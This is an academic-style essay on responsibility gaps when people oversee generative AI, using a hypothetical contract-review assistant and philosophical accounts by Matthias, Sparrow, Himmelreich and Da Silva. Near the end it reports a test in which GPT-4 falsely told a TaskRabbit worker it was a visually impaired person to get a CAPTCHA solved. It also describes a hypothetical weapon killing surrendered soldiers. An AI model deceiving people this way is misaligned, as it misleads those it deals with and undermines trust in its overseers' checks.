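# Responsibility gaps in the human oversight of generative AI

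## Responsibility and human oversight in AI-assisted work

Human oversight means directing, checking, correcting or stopping an AI system while it is in use. The people who do this are overseers, whether their job title is operator, reviewer, supervisor or auditor. Organisations appoint overseers partly to catch errors and partly to have someone answerable for the errors that get through. But if an overseer could not have understood, changed or stopped what the system did, holding them answerable is hard to justify. There may then be a responsibility gap, a shortfall between the responsibility that a case seems to call for and what can justifiably be assigned to anyone. Philosophers disagree about whether AI creates such gaps, but courts have to allocate losses in the meantime.

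*Towards Requirements Engineering for GenAI-Enabled Software* (Mao, Keung and colleagues, 2025) describes a corporate law firm that uses an AI assistant to review contracts. The assistant goes through each uploaded draft clause by clause, flags risks and proposes revisions. A paralegal approves or modifies the proposals, then passes the contract to a senior lawyer, who supervises the whole process but seldom deals with individual suggestions. Neither operates or trains the underlying model, and they have little opportunity to adjust the assistant while it works. Its suggestions are often plausible but hard to trace to a legal rule or precedent.

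Nothing goes wrong in the published scenario, but suppose the assistant fails to flag a clause that is bad for the client, the paralegal approves the revisions, the senior lawyer lets the contract go out, and the client signs it and loses money. Suppose also that the firm bought the assistant from a vendor, which built it on another company's language model. The firm is the deployer, the organisation that uses the system in its own work. The vendor and the model company are both developers.

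### Senses of "responsible"

The question of who is responsible for the client's loss can mean several things. *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012, substantially revised in 2023), an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, notes that moral responsibility overlaps with accountability, liability, blameworthiness, role and cause, and that philosophers still dispute the boundaries. The distinctions below are one workable way to draw those boundaries.

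Causal responsibility concerns what brought about the loss. The causes here were the assistant's omission, the paralegal's approval, the lawyer's decision to release the contract, the vendor's design choices and the client's own signature. Being a cause does not imply blame, since even a storm can be causally responsible for a flood. A loss also tends to have many causes. In the 1980s the Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiation machine, massively overdosed six patients and contributed to the deaths of three. Software errors, inadequate testing, a bad interface and poor follow-up of accident reports all played a part, and any one of them might have been harmless without the others. Leveson and Turner, who analysed the accidents, concluded that it was hard to place the blame on a single person.

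Role responsibility consists of the duties that come with a position, and people have it before anything happens. The paralegal's role is to check the proposed revisions, and the senior lawyer's is to supervise the review. Either could do the job properly and still be part of the causal chain, or neglect it for months with no harm to anyone.

Blameworthiness means deserving blame for a past wrong that one had no adequate excuse for. Answerability is easier to incur, because it requires only that others may rightly demand reasons, an explanation or an apology, whether or not the person deserves blame. For example, a senior lawyer who ran a sensible process and was unlucky may be blameless, but the client is still entitled to ask the lawyer what happened.

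A party is accountable when it must explain a decision to another party that can impose consequences. The firm's partners can demand an explanation from the paralegal and impose discipline if it is inadequate. The model company may also owe the client an explanation, but if no regulator, contract or court can compel one, the company is answerable but not accountable. Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026) argue in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* that giving someone the job of checking does not transfer accountability to that person. In their example, a lender's AI system proposes actions such as freezing borrowers' accounts, and one human reviews about three hundred proposals a day. They hold that the lender remains accountable for wrongful freezes, and that the reviewer's approvals are evidence of a badly designed check. They offer this as a proposition because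 no court had yet divided responsibility between an organisation that delegates work to an AI system and the person who reviews that work.

Liability is a legal duty to compensate for harm or to bear a penalty. An employer can be liable for an employee's mistake even if its managers did nothing wrong, and a person who behaved badly may have no legal liability. Deciding who must compensate a client therefore does not determine who, if anyone, deserves blame.

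### The control and knowledge conditions

Most philosophical accounts of moral responsibility require that a person could influence what happened (the control condition) and knew, or should have known, what might happen (the knowledge condition). *Computing and Moral Responsibility* adds a third condition, the freedom to act. People who act under coercion usually escape blame, so this condition would matter in the contract case if the firm had threatened to dismiss any paralegal who slowed the work down.

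Lack of control excuses people because there is no point in blaming someone for an event they could not have avoided. The paralegal had limited control. A reviewer can reject any revision the assistant proposes, but if the assistant misses a clause, there is no revision to reject. The paralegal could have found the missed clause only by reading the contract independently. Whether the paralegal had enough control therefore depends on whether the firm allowed time for that reading and whether the paralegal had the training to see the problem.

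Lack of control is a weaker excuse when people bring it on themselves. A driver who falls asleep cannot steer at the moment of the crash, but could have pulled over an hour earlier. Similarly, a senior lawyer who ended all independent review of contracts to save money could hardly claim afterwards that nobody could have caught the error.

Ignorance similarly excuses a person who could not reasonably have known that an act might lead to harm, but not one whose ignorance was itself negligent. What counts as negligent depends partly on what people in the field have learned by then. Philosophers' standard example in computing, which the Stanford entry takes from Friedman, is a programmer who released an experimental "worm", a piece of code that copies itself, on the early internet. It replicated much faster than he had expected and got out of control. Worms were new at the time, and Friedman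 asked whether the programmer had been negligent if he had not anticipated the consequences, though nobody would accept that excuse today.

In 2026 a lawyer cannot credibly claim not to have known that AI systems miss things, but not knowing about a particular weakness can be a legitimate excuse. If an AI assistant could not process schedules attached to a contract, and the vendor knew this but didn't disclose it, a paralegal using it has a good excuse and the vendor is at fault. If the vendor documented the weakness and the firm never passed the warning on, the firm is to blame for its own or its staff's ignorance.

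Judges in several American states have used risk scores in sentencing and parole decisions without fully understanding how the software calculated them, in part because the method was proprietary. Even a diligent judge could not have found out. But someone who relies on a score knowing that it cannot be inspected has accepted a risk, and so has a weaker excuse than someone who did not know there was anything to inspect. One Therac-25 operator testified that they had become used to the machine's many cryptic error messages, most of which had nothing to do with patient safety. The operator tended to ignore them, and so did not notice when the machine was set to give an overdose. It is hard to call that ignorance innocent or to blame it entirely on the operator, since the people who designed the messages had in effect taught users to disregard them.

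### Generative AI and AI agents

Generative AI produces new text, images, code or other material in response to a request. The contract assistant uses a language model, which its developer trained on a very large body of text to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) from the tokens before it. The model produces a paragraph by repeating this prediction, adding each new token to the input for the next.

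Each prediction is a set of probabilities, one for every possible next token. The software usually picks a token at random according to these probabilities, instead of always taking the most likely one. This is the main reason the same request can produce different outputs. One different token early on changes the input for everything after it. In a hypothetical case where the model has an 80% chance of starting a warning when it reaches the bad clause, one run in five, on average, contains no warning. The chance that five separate runs all contain it is 0.8 to the fifth power, or about 33%. A paralegal who reruns the contract after the loss may well see the warning and be unable to reproduce the failure.

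According to Darapaneni and colleagues, a company that uses a proprietary model through its developer's API controls the prompt, the other material it supplies, and the safeguards around the call, but not the training data, the model's internal parameters, or the timing of updates. In the contract case, that company is the vendor. The law firm reaches the model through the vendor, and an assistant the firm tested in the spring may be running on a different model by the autumn.

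An AI agent is a model together with software that lets it take actions. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, an ongoing set of measurements by an organisation that evaluates AI systems, calls this software a "scaffold" and describes it as giving the model tools and managing the interaction loop. The model puts out an instruction, such as to search a database or run a program. The scaffold carries it out and feeds the result back, and the cycle repeats until the task is done or a limit stops it. Agents have more autonomy than a chatbot in the sense that fewer steps wait for a person's decision. The contract assistant is a borderline case, since it works through a whole document by itself but only proposes changes. If it also sent the revised draft to the other side, it would clearly be an agent.

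Agents also vary from run to run. METR runs each of its tasks six times. On tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours, an agent using GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025, succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on about another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The mixed results are harder for an overseer to deal with, because one success is weak evidence that the next attempt will succeed.

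### In, on and over the loop

A person *in the loop* approves each output before it takes effect. A person *on the loop* monitors and can step in, but the system runs without waiting for approval. A person *over the loop* sets the terms beforehand and reviews results afterwards. The paralegal is in the loop because every revision needs the paralegal's approval. One person can hold more than one position. The senior lawyer is on the loop while supervising live work, and would be over it when deciding which types of contract the assistant may handle or reviewing last quarter's files.

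*Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) gives an example from medicine in which a radiologist overrides an inaccurate AI output and changes the report for that patient, while a clinical safety officer looks for patterns across cases and a governance committee restricts the tool to certain patient groups. The radiologist can protect the patient at hand, but a weakness that shows only across hundreds of scans is more likely to be found by the safety officer or the committee, after the tool has already been used on some patients.

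Each position can fail in a different way. Darapaneni and colleagues call approval of every decision the strongest and slowest form of control, and warn that it degrades into rubber-stamping under a heavy workload. Monitoring depends on vigilance, which fades, and retrospective review finds harm to individuals late. Darapaneni and colleagues recommend combining the positions according to what is at stake.

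Baum and Laux distinguish more sharply between a person in the loop and a person on the loop. On their account, which *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) adopts, a person in the loop is part of the process, which produces no output without their contribution. A person on the loop stands outside the process and can correct it, and only this role counts as oversight proper. Routine approval is therefore not oversight. That seems right, but the classification is too strict for the paralegal, whose approval is a necessary step and also a chance to correct the assistant. Whether the paralegal provides oversight depends on whether they exercise any judgement before approving.

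The term "human in the loop" is used loosely. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) recounts its separate histories in aviation, autonomous weapons and machine learning. *A Decoupled Human-in-the-Loop System for Controlled Autonomy in Agentic Workflows* (2026) applies it to systems in which AI makes most routine decisions and people handle the exceptions, which is closer to "human on the loop." A company's promise to keep a human in the loop therefore means very little unless the company specifies what that person must do.

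The choice of position matters more as agents do longer stretches of work alone. In October 2026, agents at OpenAI completed, without human intervention, an estimated 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13% to 35%. These figures come from EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), which summarises OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). OpenAI cautioned that its researchers may have changed which tasks they handed over, so the rise does not measure improvement in the agents alone. None of the tasks were legal work.

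Nobody can sensibly approve every step of such a task, so many agents ask their users for permission at certain points. This turns users who only wanted the work done into overseers. Darapaneni and colleagues suggest approval for whole classes of action, with a queue for human review and a record of what the agent did. Someone then has to decide in advance which actions are dangerous enough to need a human decision, and a monitor has to distinguish harmful actions from merely unusual ones.

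## What counts as a responsibility gap

Suppose the client in the contract case complains, and the firm replies that everyone involved did their job properly. Whether that leaves a responsibility gap depends on the facts and on how one defines the term. Philosophers have proposed several definitions, and the same case can count as a gap under one but not another.

### Competing definitions

Da Silva (2024), in *Responsibility Gaps*, gives the broadest definition. A gap exists when people have robust intuitions that a certain amount of responsibility is called for, but no person or set of people can bear that much under the leading accounts of moral responsibility. Da Silva adds that the intuitions should also plausibly be justified, so a passing wish for somebody to blame is not enough. A gap can exist even if some people are responsible. In the standard examples, several people are responsible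 for parts of what happened, but not to a degree that covers all the harm.

Since this definition sets theories against intuitions, either could be wrong. One response is to revise the theory, for instance by relaxing the control condition. *When to Fill Responsibility Gaps* also allows for keeping the theory and accepting the mismatch. Identifying a gap therefore does not settle whether anyone should address it.

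Himmelreich (2019), in *Responsibility for Killer Robots*, has a narrower definition, built around cases like the following. A commander orders an autonomous drone to patrol a region and engage legitimate targets. The drone bombs a column of soldiers who have shown that they want to surrender, because it wrongly identified them as legitimate targets. On Himmelreich's definition, a situation gives rise to a gap if and only if it meets three conditions:

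1. A merely minimal agent does something (the Minimal Agency condition).
2. No one is responsible for it (the Responsibility Void condition).
3. If a human had done it, that human would be responsible for it (the Lack of Moral Agency condition).

A merely minimal agent can form beliefs, decide and act, but cannot be responsible for what it does. Himmelreich's examples are autonomous weapons, computer programs and groups that act as agents. The three conditions define what Himmelreich calls one important kind of gap, so there may be others.

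Köhler, Roughley and Sauer, whose conditions Da Silva quotes, explicitly allow for gaps of degree. They set two conditions for a responsibility gap. First, it seems fitting to hold some person or persons to account for something to a certain degree. Second, either there is no one it is fitting to hold to account for it, or there are candidates but the degree to which it is fitting to hold them individually to account does not match the first. Da Silva treats these conditions as necessary but possibly not sufficient.

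The word "individually" in Köhler and colleagues' conditions is a problem. Blame does not come in units, but suppose it did and a case called for ten. If three people deserve four, three and three, their shares add up to ten, so there is no gap on Da Silva's definition. Read literally, Köhler and colleagues' conditions still allow a gap, because no individual deserves all ten. But then almost any mistake that several people share could be a gap, so it seems better to add up the shares. If the three people deserve only two, one and one, there is a gap on either reading because six units are missing.

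*Artificial agents* (Veluwenkamp and Hindriks, 2024) defines a responsibility gap as a case in which blame is fitting for something an artificial agent did, but no human being can be blamed for it. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks count companies and states as artificial agents, as well as machines, because people make all of them. A footnote mentions a version with degrees, in which people deserve some blame, but less than the severity of the event warrants. They use their definition to argue that there are no gaps, so a person can accept a definition of a gap without believing that any exist.

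### A storm, a ferry and a contract

The table compares three of these definitions on three cases: a storm that destroys a house despite all reasonable precautions, a ferry disaster at a badly run company, and the missed clause in the contract.

| Definition | Storm | Ferry | Contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| Da Silva | No gap | Gap if everyone's responsibility together falls short | Depends on who was at fault, and how badly |
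| Himmelreich | No gap | Gap only if the company is a minimal agent and no one is responsible for what it did | No gap if the harmful act was a person's |
| Köhler and colleagues | No gap | Probably a gap of degree | Possibly a gap of degree |

The storm leaves no responsibility gap under any of the definitions, but the reasons differ. The owner of the house may well want someone to blame, but as Da Silva notes, all sides accept that it would be unreasonable to expect anyone to be morally responsible, so no responsibility is missing. For Himmelreich, there is no gap because a storm does not act and so does not meet the Minimal Agency condition.

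A bear that mauls a hiker, on the other hand, does act. Nobody is responsible for the attack, but a human who did the same thing would be. All three of Himmelreich's conditions hold, yet few people would think there was a gap in responsibility. Himmelreich concedes in a note that the definition seems to include the actions of animals, and says this raises the question of why gaps are morally problematic, if they are. A better conclusion is that the definition lacks a condition that Da Silva requires, as do Köhler and colleagues, which is that the case itself has to call for someone to answer for it.

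The ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* capsized just outside the Belgian port of Zeebrugge on 6 March 1987, and nearly two hundred people died. The philosopher Philip Pettit, whom Da Silva quotes, uses it as an example of a responsibility gap. The official inquiry found the company extremely sloppy, with poor routines of checking and management. But the courts identified nobody, in the company or on board, whose fault was serious enough to justify what might seem a fitting penalty.

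*Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025) disagrees, arguing that several people were morally responsible. A crew member had gone to sleep and left the ship's doors open, someone else had failed to check them, and the designers had left out lights. According to this account, the difficulty is knowing who was responsible for what, and to what extent.

That objection works only against a definition on which no one at all is responsible, not against a gap of degree, because several people can be responsible and still not be responsible enough. It is harder to decide how much responsibility is enough. If the number of deaths sets the amount, small lapses may never add up to it, and most large accidents will leave a gap. If the seriousness of the wrongdoing sets the amount, there may be no shortfall, since falling asleep on duty is the same fault whether or not the ship sinks.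 Pettit's example depends on more than the death toll, because the inquiry found serious fault in how the company was run and the courts could not trace a fault of that seriousness to individuals.

*When to Fill Responsibility Gaps* gives a cleaner version, in which a ship takes an approved but riskier route. The crew is trained and the maintenance is routine, though sloppy, and no individual or combination of individuals is fully responsible for the resulting harm. The example shows what a gap would be like, but it cannot show that any exist, because it stipulates that the people's responsibility falls short.

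Whether the ferry case involves a gap under Himmelreich's definition depends on which action one asks about. If the action is leaving the doors open, a human being did it, so there is no gap. If it is running ships without proper checks, the company did it, and there is a gap if the company is a merely minimal agent and no one is responsible for that action. Pettit's solution is to hold the company itself responsible, which is possible only where there is a company or a similarly organised group. *When to Fill Responsibility Gaps* gives the example of a diagnostic AI built by separate people working on parts of it in a garage, who may not form such a group. In the contract case, the law firm, the vendor and the model company are each an organisation, but they don't form such a group together.

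In the contract case, if the vendor concealed a known weakness, its fault is probably serious enough to leave no gap. Suppose instead that there were three small lapses: the paralegal skimmed one page at the end of a long day, the senior lawyer sampled fewer files than usual, and the vendor disclosed the weakness on page forty of a manual. If the client lost a fortune, there may be a gap of degree, though again only if the size of the loss affects how much responsibility the case calls for.

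Now suppose nobody was careless. The firm tested the assistant thoroughly, and the paralegal read the whole contract with ordinary professional care but also missed the clause. Under Da Silva's definition, whether this is a responsibility gap depends on whether the demand for someone to blame persists once the client learns what happened. It may not, because people generally accept that careful lawyers sometimes miss things. In that respect the loss would be more like the storm, although the firm would still be answerable.

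Himmelreich's conditions fit this kind of oversight poorly. The assistant might count as a minimal agent, since Himmelreich uses "decide" in a thin sense that covers a driverless car stopping at a traffic light. But the senior lawyer released the contract, and a human's act does not meet the Minimal Agency condition. Wherever a person approves each output, one can describe the harmful act as that person's, and the conditions then rule out a gap, however little the person understood or could have changed. The conditions suit an AI agent that sends the contract out by itself. Even there, a human who missed the clause would be responsible only if they had been careless, and it is not obvious what carelessness would be in a machine.

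Of these definitions, Da Silva's is the most useful for human oversight. It leaves open how much responsibility an approval carries, which is what people usually disagree about after an overseer has approved something. Its weakness is that it depends on intuitions. Two reasonable people may differ over how much responsibility a case demands, and the definition provides no way to settle the disagreement.

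### Four gaps

The discussion so far has mostly been about blame. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, argue that there are at least four gaps, in culpability, moral accountability, public accountability and active responsibility. They think these gaps existed before machine learning, since bureaucracies and companies could already leave nobody to blame, and that AI makes them worse by adding opacity and involving more people and organisations.

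Santoni de Sio and Mecacci use "culpability" to mean blameworthiness. A culpability gap exists when people contribute to a harm but each has a legitimate excuse. Their example is an avoidable road crash, involving an automated driving system, that no individual could have predicted or prevented. Matthias had this kind of gap in mind when he introduced the term "responsibility gap" in 2004, writing about machines that learn. With generative AI, a culpability gap might arise when a model update makes the contract assistant worse at spotting a rare type of clause. The model company had no reason to test for that clause, the vendor's checks did not reveal the change, and the firm had tested the earlier version. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci worry that the more often people have such excuses, the less reason they have to prevent harm, and the less likely victims are to receive compensation.

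Moral accountability is the duty to explain one's reasons and actions to other people, and is close to answerability. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci describe a doctor who uses an AI system to make a diagnosis and cannot explain the reasons for it to the patient. A manager who has a chatbot write staff appraisals could be in the same position. If an employee asks why the appraisal calls her reluctant to take advice, the manager may have no reason to give, because the model wrote the phrase and the manager accepted it as plausible.

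Public accountability means that public bodies answer to a public forum. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci argue that digital systems have weakened it by moving discretion from the officials who dealt with citizens to programmers and data analysts. Many of these work for private contractors, and the public rarely sees what they do. For example, a housing office might use a vendor's language model to summarise applications, and one summary might omit the applicant's disability. If the applicant appealed, the office might be unable to explain the omission, and the vendor could refuse to disclose its instructions to the model.

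Active responsibility, which resembles role responsibility, consists of duties to prevent harm and promote shared values. A gap can open because people do not recognise a duty, or because they lack the ability or motivation to fulfil it. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci illustrate the first with an IT manager who sincerely believes that protecting users' privacy is not her job, and the second with soldiers who know the law of war but do not have the training to use an AI weapon lawfully. The first kind of gap could also open in a company that makes a chatbot if nobody thought it was their job to check how the chatbot replies to users in distress.

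Da Silva objects to treating these gaps as one broad problem, because they have different causes and may need different remedies. Requiring AI systems to be explainable might improve public accountability but still leave a culpability gap. The housing office could fully explain how the model came to drop the disability from the summary, and the applicant could still have no one to blame. The explanation would not provide redress either.

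The objection is good, and the examples suggest taking it further. The manager who cannot explain the appraisal is clearly still answerable for it, so in Da Silva's sense there is no gap, only a duty that the manager cannot carry out. If a distressed user of the chatbot comes to harm, the failure to assign anyone to check the replies is a reason to blame the company or its managers. Neglecting an active responsibility can therefore prevent a culpability gap by making someone blameworthy. This gives some support to Santoni de Sio and Mecacci's view that the four gaps are connected and that dealing with one often means attending to another.

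Da Silva counts gaps in answerability as well as gaps in blame. An answerability gap can arise when nobody is in a position to give the explanation or apology that a case calls for. For instance, a new chief executive may apologise for something the company did years earlier, but it is unclear whether someone who played no part in it can genuinely do so.

### Problems that resemble responsibility gaps

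Danaher (2016), in *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap*, describes a mismatch between the human desire for retribution and the absence of anyone who is an appropriate subject of retributive blame. People can have this desire whether or not anyone deserves punishment, so a retribution gap can exist without a responsibility gap. If a company is fully responsible for a death, for example, the victim's family may still want someone to suffer for it, and a company cannot feel pain. A responsibility gap can also exist without a retribution gap, as when a case calls for more responsibility than anyone bears but the client wants only an apology and compensation.

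Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, citing Danaher, warn that people may look for a scapegoat when their desire for retribution is unsatisfied. The overseer of AI-assisted work is an easy scapegoat because their name is on the approval. Dismissing the paralegal might satisfy an angry client. But if the paralegal had no real chance to catch the error, the firm would have treated an employee unfairly, and no one would justifiably bear more responsibility than before.

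Gaps can also concern who must put things right. In *Filling collective duty gaps*, Collins (2017) says a collective duty gap exists when a group has caused harm that requires a remedy, but too few of its members, or none, did harm that would justify giving them individual duties to provide it. Her examples include plane crashes and climate change. In a passage quoted by Da Silva, Collins says that duty gaps arise out of responsibility gaps but are "more morally tractable". In the contract case, for example, someone ought to recheck the other contracts that the assistant reviewed that month. The firm can do this, or a court or regulator can order it to, without anyone first establishing who deserves blame.

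Duty gaps and gaps in active responsibility both concern future conduct, but in Collins's cases of a duty gap there is not enough reason to give the duty to any particular person. In the gaps in active responsibility that Santoni de Sio and Mecacci describe, people have a duty that they fail to recognise or cannot fulfil, and the remedy is more likely to be training, time or clearer job descriptions.

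Finally, someone may be responsible even though no one can find out who. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* uses the example of stepping in chewing gum. Whoever dropped it did something wrong and deserves a reprimand, but is long gone. The same difficulty can arise when many people contributed to a harm, which philosophers call the problem of many hands. In a true responsibility gap, more information would not help, because no one is responsible.

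Veluwenkamp (2025), in *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be*, considers the current concept defective and proposes replacing it with two others, "epistemic responsibility gaps", where the challenge is to identify who is to blame, and "control misalignments", where the distribution of control is wrong. On that usage the chewing gum could count as a gap. The proposal has some merit, since a victim who cannot find the responsible person is hardly better off than one for whom no one is responsible. But an organisation can do more about the difficulty of finding the person. If the law firm records which version of the assistant it used, what warnings appeared and who dismissed them, it can find out whether the paralegal ignored a warning about the bad clause or never received one.

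## The argument that no one is responsible, and the replies

Matthias's *The responsibility gap* (2004) makes the best-known argument that machines create responsibility gaps. Most of the later literature disputes one or more of its premises, while some accepts the conclusion but questions whether the gaps matter.

### Matthias's argument

Matthias begins with ordinary machines. A manufacturer specifies what a machine will do in normal use, and an operator who switches it on accepts responsibility for the results. People who burn their houses down with a candle are responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible, because candles are not supposed to explode and the owner could not have controlled it.

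Machines that learn in use upset this arrangement. Matthias gives the example of a lift system that adapts to the traffic in an office tower and one day leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour. He misses a meeting, which leads to a large financial loss. The manufacturer may be able to prove that waiting times will approach a minimum in the long run, but cannot predict what a lift will do on a given afternoon. In another of his examples, an advanced version of AIBO, Sony's robot dog, learns that galloping saves battery power and runs into a child. Nobody at Sony programmed it to gallop, and the parents only switched it on.

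The argument can be set out as follows:

1. A person is responsible for what a machine does only if they knew the relevant facts and had enough control over it.
2. The makers of a learning machine cannot predict or control what it will do in a particular situation.
3. Its operators cannot do so either.
4. The machine itself cannot be responsible.
5. There are no other candidates.
6. Therefore, no one is responsible for some of the things that learning machines do.

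Matthias argues mainly for the second and third premises. A programmer who writes every line of a conventional program can find and correct any mistake in it. A neural network contains no list of what it has learned, so people have to infer this from how it behaves in tests. Some systems also learn by trial and error while in use, which makes errors unavoidable. Operators are no better able to find and correct mistakes when the machine has information they lack or works too fast for them to follow.

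The fourth premise, that the machine itself is not responsible, gets very little defence. Matthias attributes the faulty behaviour to the machine and not to its designer or operator, but he treats the gap as a problem about human responsibility. The argument still needs the premise, because there would be no gap if the machine were responsible.

Matthias deals with human oversight in a footnote. A system that diagnoses lung cancer in places without a pathologist sometimes wrongly diagnoses healthy people. A human expert could verify each diagnosis and take responsibility for it, but Matthias points out that nobody would need the machine if there were enough experts. This is a fair point about a remote clinic, but a law firm that uses an AI assistant to save time already has people who can read contracts. Matthias also says that supervision can be impossible "for economic reasons", which is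 too lenient on organisations that could afford it but would prefer not to pay.

### Sparrow's killer robots

In *Killer Robots*, Sparrow (2007) imagines an autonomous aircraft that bombs a column of soldiers who have clearly surrendered. Unlike Himmelreich's drone, which mistook such soldiers for legitimate targets, the aircraft kills them deliberately, perhaps because guarding prisoners would be too burdensome. A human who did this would be charged with war crimes, so Sparrow asks whom to charge when the aircraft does it.

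The programmers are to blame if they were negligent. But if they warned the buyer that the weapon might attack the wrong targets, whoever sends it into battle takes on that responsibility. Also, the more the weapon's choices reflect its own experience, the less they have to do with its programmers. Sparrow compares the programmers to parents whose children have grown up and left home.

The commanding officer is the next candidate. An officer who orders an artillery barrage is responsible even for the shells that land off target, and Sparrow accepts that the same is true of existing autonomous weapons. He thinks it would be unfair to hold the officer responsible for a weapon that really chooses its own targets, because the officer's orders would influence but not determine what it did.

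The remaining candidate for responsibility is the machine. Sparrow argues that nothing can be responsible unless it can be punished, and that punishment must involve suffering. An army could dock a robot's wages or scrap it, but this would be punishment only if people who later found the robot innocent would feel they had seriously wronged it. A robot that met this standard would be a moral person, so sending it to war in place of a soldier would just put a different person at risk.

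Sparrow compares such weapons to child soldiers, who have too much autonomy for their commanders to control them and too little to be responsible themselves. He goes further than Matthias and concludes that using these weapons would be wrong, because a war is just only if someone can justly bear responsibility for the deaths in it. An army could insist on holding the officer responsible, but it would risk punishing people for things they could not control.

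Sparrow expects that requiring human approval would avoid the problem only for a time, because combat will become too fast for people. He also thinks that a version of the problem arises even when a human makes the final decision. A fighter pilot may decide to shoot because an AI system has marked an aircraft on the display as hostile. If the marking was wrong, the pilot acted on a judgement that someone or something else made. A paralegal who approves a contract because an AI assistant flagged no risks is in a similar position, though with more time to check.

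### Language models and known error rates

Language models fit the argument less well than Matthias's lifts, which keep changing after they leave the factory. A language model's internal parameters usually stay the same between releases, so the developer can test the same model that customers will use. This weakens the second premise, although an agent that keeps notes on earlier tasks does adapt in use. The developer still cannot directly see what the model has learned, and the random choice of tokens makes individual outputs hard to predict.

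People can often know roughly how frequently a model goes wrong. Suppose the contract assistant misses a harmful clause in one contract out of 200. If the firm uses it on 1,000 contracts a year, it will miss about five. If the misses are independent, the chance of a year without any is 0.995 to the thousandth power, or about 0.7%. Partners who have seen the test results therefore know that some contracts will be affected, even though no one can say which.

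Matthias anticipated this reply and rejected it. He says in a footnote that even if 97% of lifts run within 1% of their best performance, that is no guarantee against errors and so no useful answer to the question of responsibility. But the knowledge condition does not require a guarantee. A pharmacist who knows that one bottle in 200 has the wrong label, and sells them all anyway, cannot use ignorance of which bottle it was as an excuse. Known error rates make a language model more like artillery than like Sparrow's vengeful robot, and Sparrow agrees that the officer is responsible for artillery.

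Other behaviour is harder to express as an error rate, and knowing how often a model misses clauses would not warn anyone that it might lie. *The Start Button Problem* (Calderonio, 2025) discusses a test that the Alignment Research Center ran on GPT-4, an OpenAI model released in 2023. The model needed someone to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out bots, and contacted a worker on the odd-jobs site TaskRabbit. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, it claimed to be a person with a vision impairment. The experimenters had given it hints but had not told it to lie.

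Calderonio compares such cases to an automated car factory that starts when a person presses a button. One day a part is missing, and the robots improvise a substitute and build a car that nobody designed. He denies that the robots decided anything, because they were running a program built to adapt, but he concedes that it may be too much to hold the person who pressed the button responsible for everything that followed. As with the internet worm, how much responsibility is reasonable depends partly on when the person acted. For example, a company that deploys an agent in 2026 cannot say that it never expected a model to lie.

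### Foresight and reasonable risks

*Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* argues against the first premise using the case of a driver with epilepsy who has a seizure at the wheel and seriously injures a cyclist. Like a driver who falls asleep, this driver is responsible despite having no control at the moment of the crash. Not knowing when a seizure would come is no excuse, because the driver knew of the risk. The paper applies the same reasoning to commanders who deploy autonomous weapons and to owners of self-driving cars, who can foresee the kinds of accident that may happen, if not the time and place. There might still be a responsibility gap if the consequences were unforeseeable.

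The example is persuasive partly because the driver's risk sounds like a bad one to take. Suppose instead that the driver has taken medication and had no seizures for ten years, and that a doctor and the licensing authority have approved a return to driving. This driver also knows there is some risk, as every driver does, but few people would blame them for the accident. Knowingly taking a risk is culpable only if taking it was wrong or the person failed to take proper precautions.

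Even when the risk was reasonable and the precautions were adequate, the driver owes the cyclist an explanation, and some philosophers hold that people must answer for harm they cause through no fault of their own. Somebody should also pay the cyclist's medical bills. But neither obligation amounts to blame, and believers in responsibility gaps will say that blame is still missing.

Matthias's own treatment of accidents makes that hard to maintain. He describes a technician on Earth who steers a vehicle into a hole on Mars because of a sandstorm and a 20-minute radio delay. He holds that nobody is responsible and society bears the cost, and he sees nothing troubling in this. He then supposes that the vehicle learns to judge terrain for itself and falls into a hole. The two obvious differences are that the vehicle chose the route and that such accidents will become more common as people use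 more of these machines. The vehicle's choice matters only if such choices call for blame, which is what the argument was supposed to show. The growing number of accidents is a good reason to arrange insurance, but it does not show that blame is warranted and no one can bear it.

For errors that occur at a known rate, most of the argument should be about whether the risk was reasonable. Missing one clause in 200 contracts might be acceptable if lawyers working alone miss as many, but reckless if another hour's reading would catch nearly all such errors. It also matters who benefits from taking the risk. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025) points out that the owner of an AI agent may reap the benefits while third parties bear the risk. In this example, the law firm saves on labour, and the client loses money if a clause is missed. A client who knew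 this and paid a lower fee has less reason to complain than one who thought a lawyer had read every page.

This way of assigning responsibility also applies only to the people who decided to take the risk. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* calls the user the most obvious culprit. That fits the owner of a self-driving car, who both chooses the car and rides in it. But at the firm, the partners chose the assistant and the paralegal uses it. If the paralegal had no say in the decision to accept five missed clauses a year, they can be blamed only for how they did their own part of the work.

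### Control by commanders, partners and designers

Himmelreich accepts that responsibility requires control and argues that commanders have it. By his definition, a commander controls an outcome if some order would bring it about in all relevantly similar situations, and if it would not happen in any of them without that order. A commander who sends a drone to find and engage legitimate targets does not control whether it bombs a particular column, because in a similar situation it might have picked another target or none. But the commander does control whether there is any chance of a bombing, which Himmelreich calls a probabilistic outcome.

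Himmelreich supports the distinction with the case of a killer who starts a machine that will kill one of two victims at random. The killer has no control over which of them dies, but nobody would accept that as an excuse. Since the killer has bad intentions and most commanders do not, Himmelreich adds a second case, in which the head of a mountain rescue service orders an attempt to save an injured climber, knowing it is dangerous, and both the climber and a ranger die. The head of the service may deserve no blame, but still has to answer for the decision.

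One objection is that this control is very limited. The outcome that the commander controls includes the possibility that the drone bombs nothing, so the commander controls only whether to take the risk. The families of the dead may want someone to be responsible for those particular deaths, but Himmelreich denies that the commander is. He replies that people have a clear intuition that the commander is responsible, but no clear intuition about what for. This is plausible, since a partner who introduced an untested assistant across the whole firm deserves blame for doing so, and would deserve it equally if a different client had lost money.

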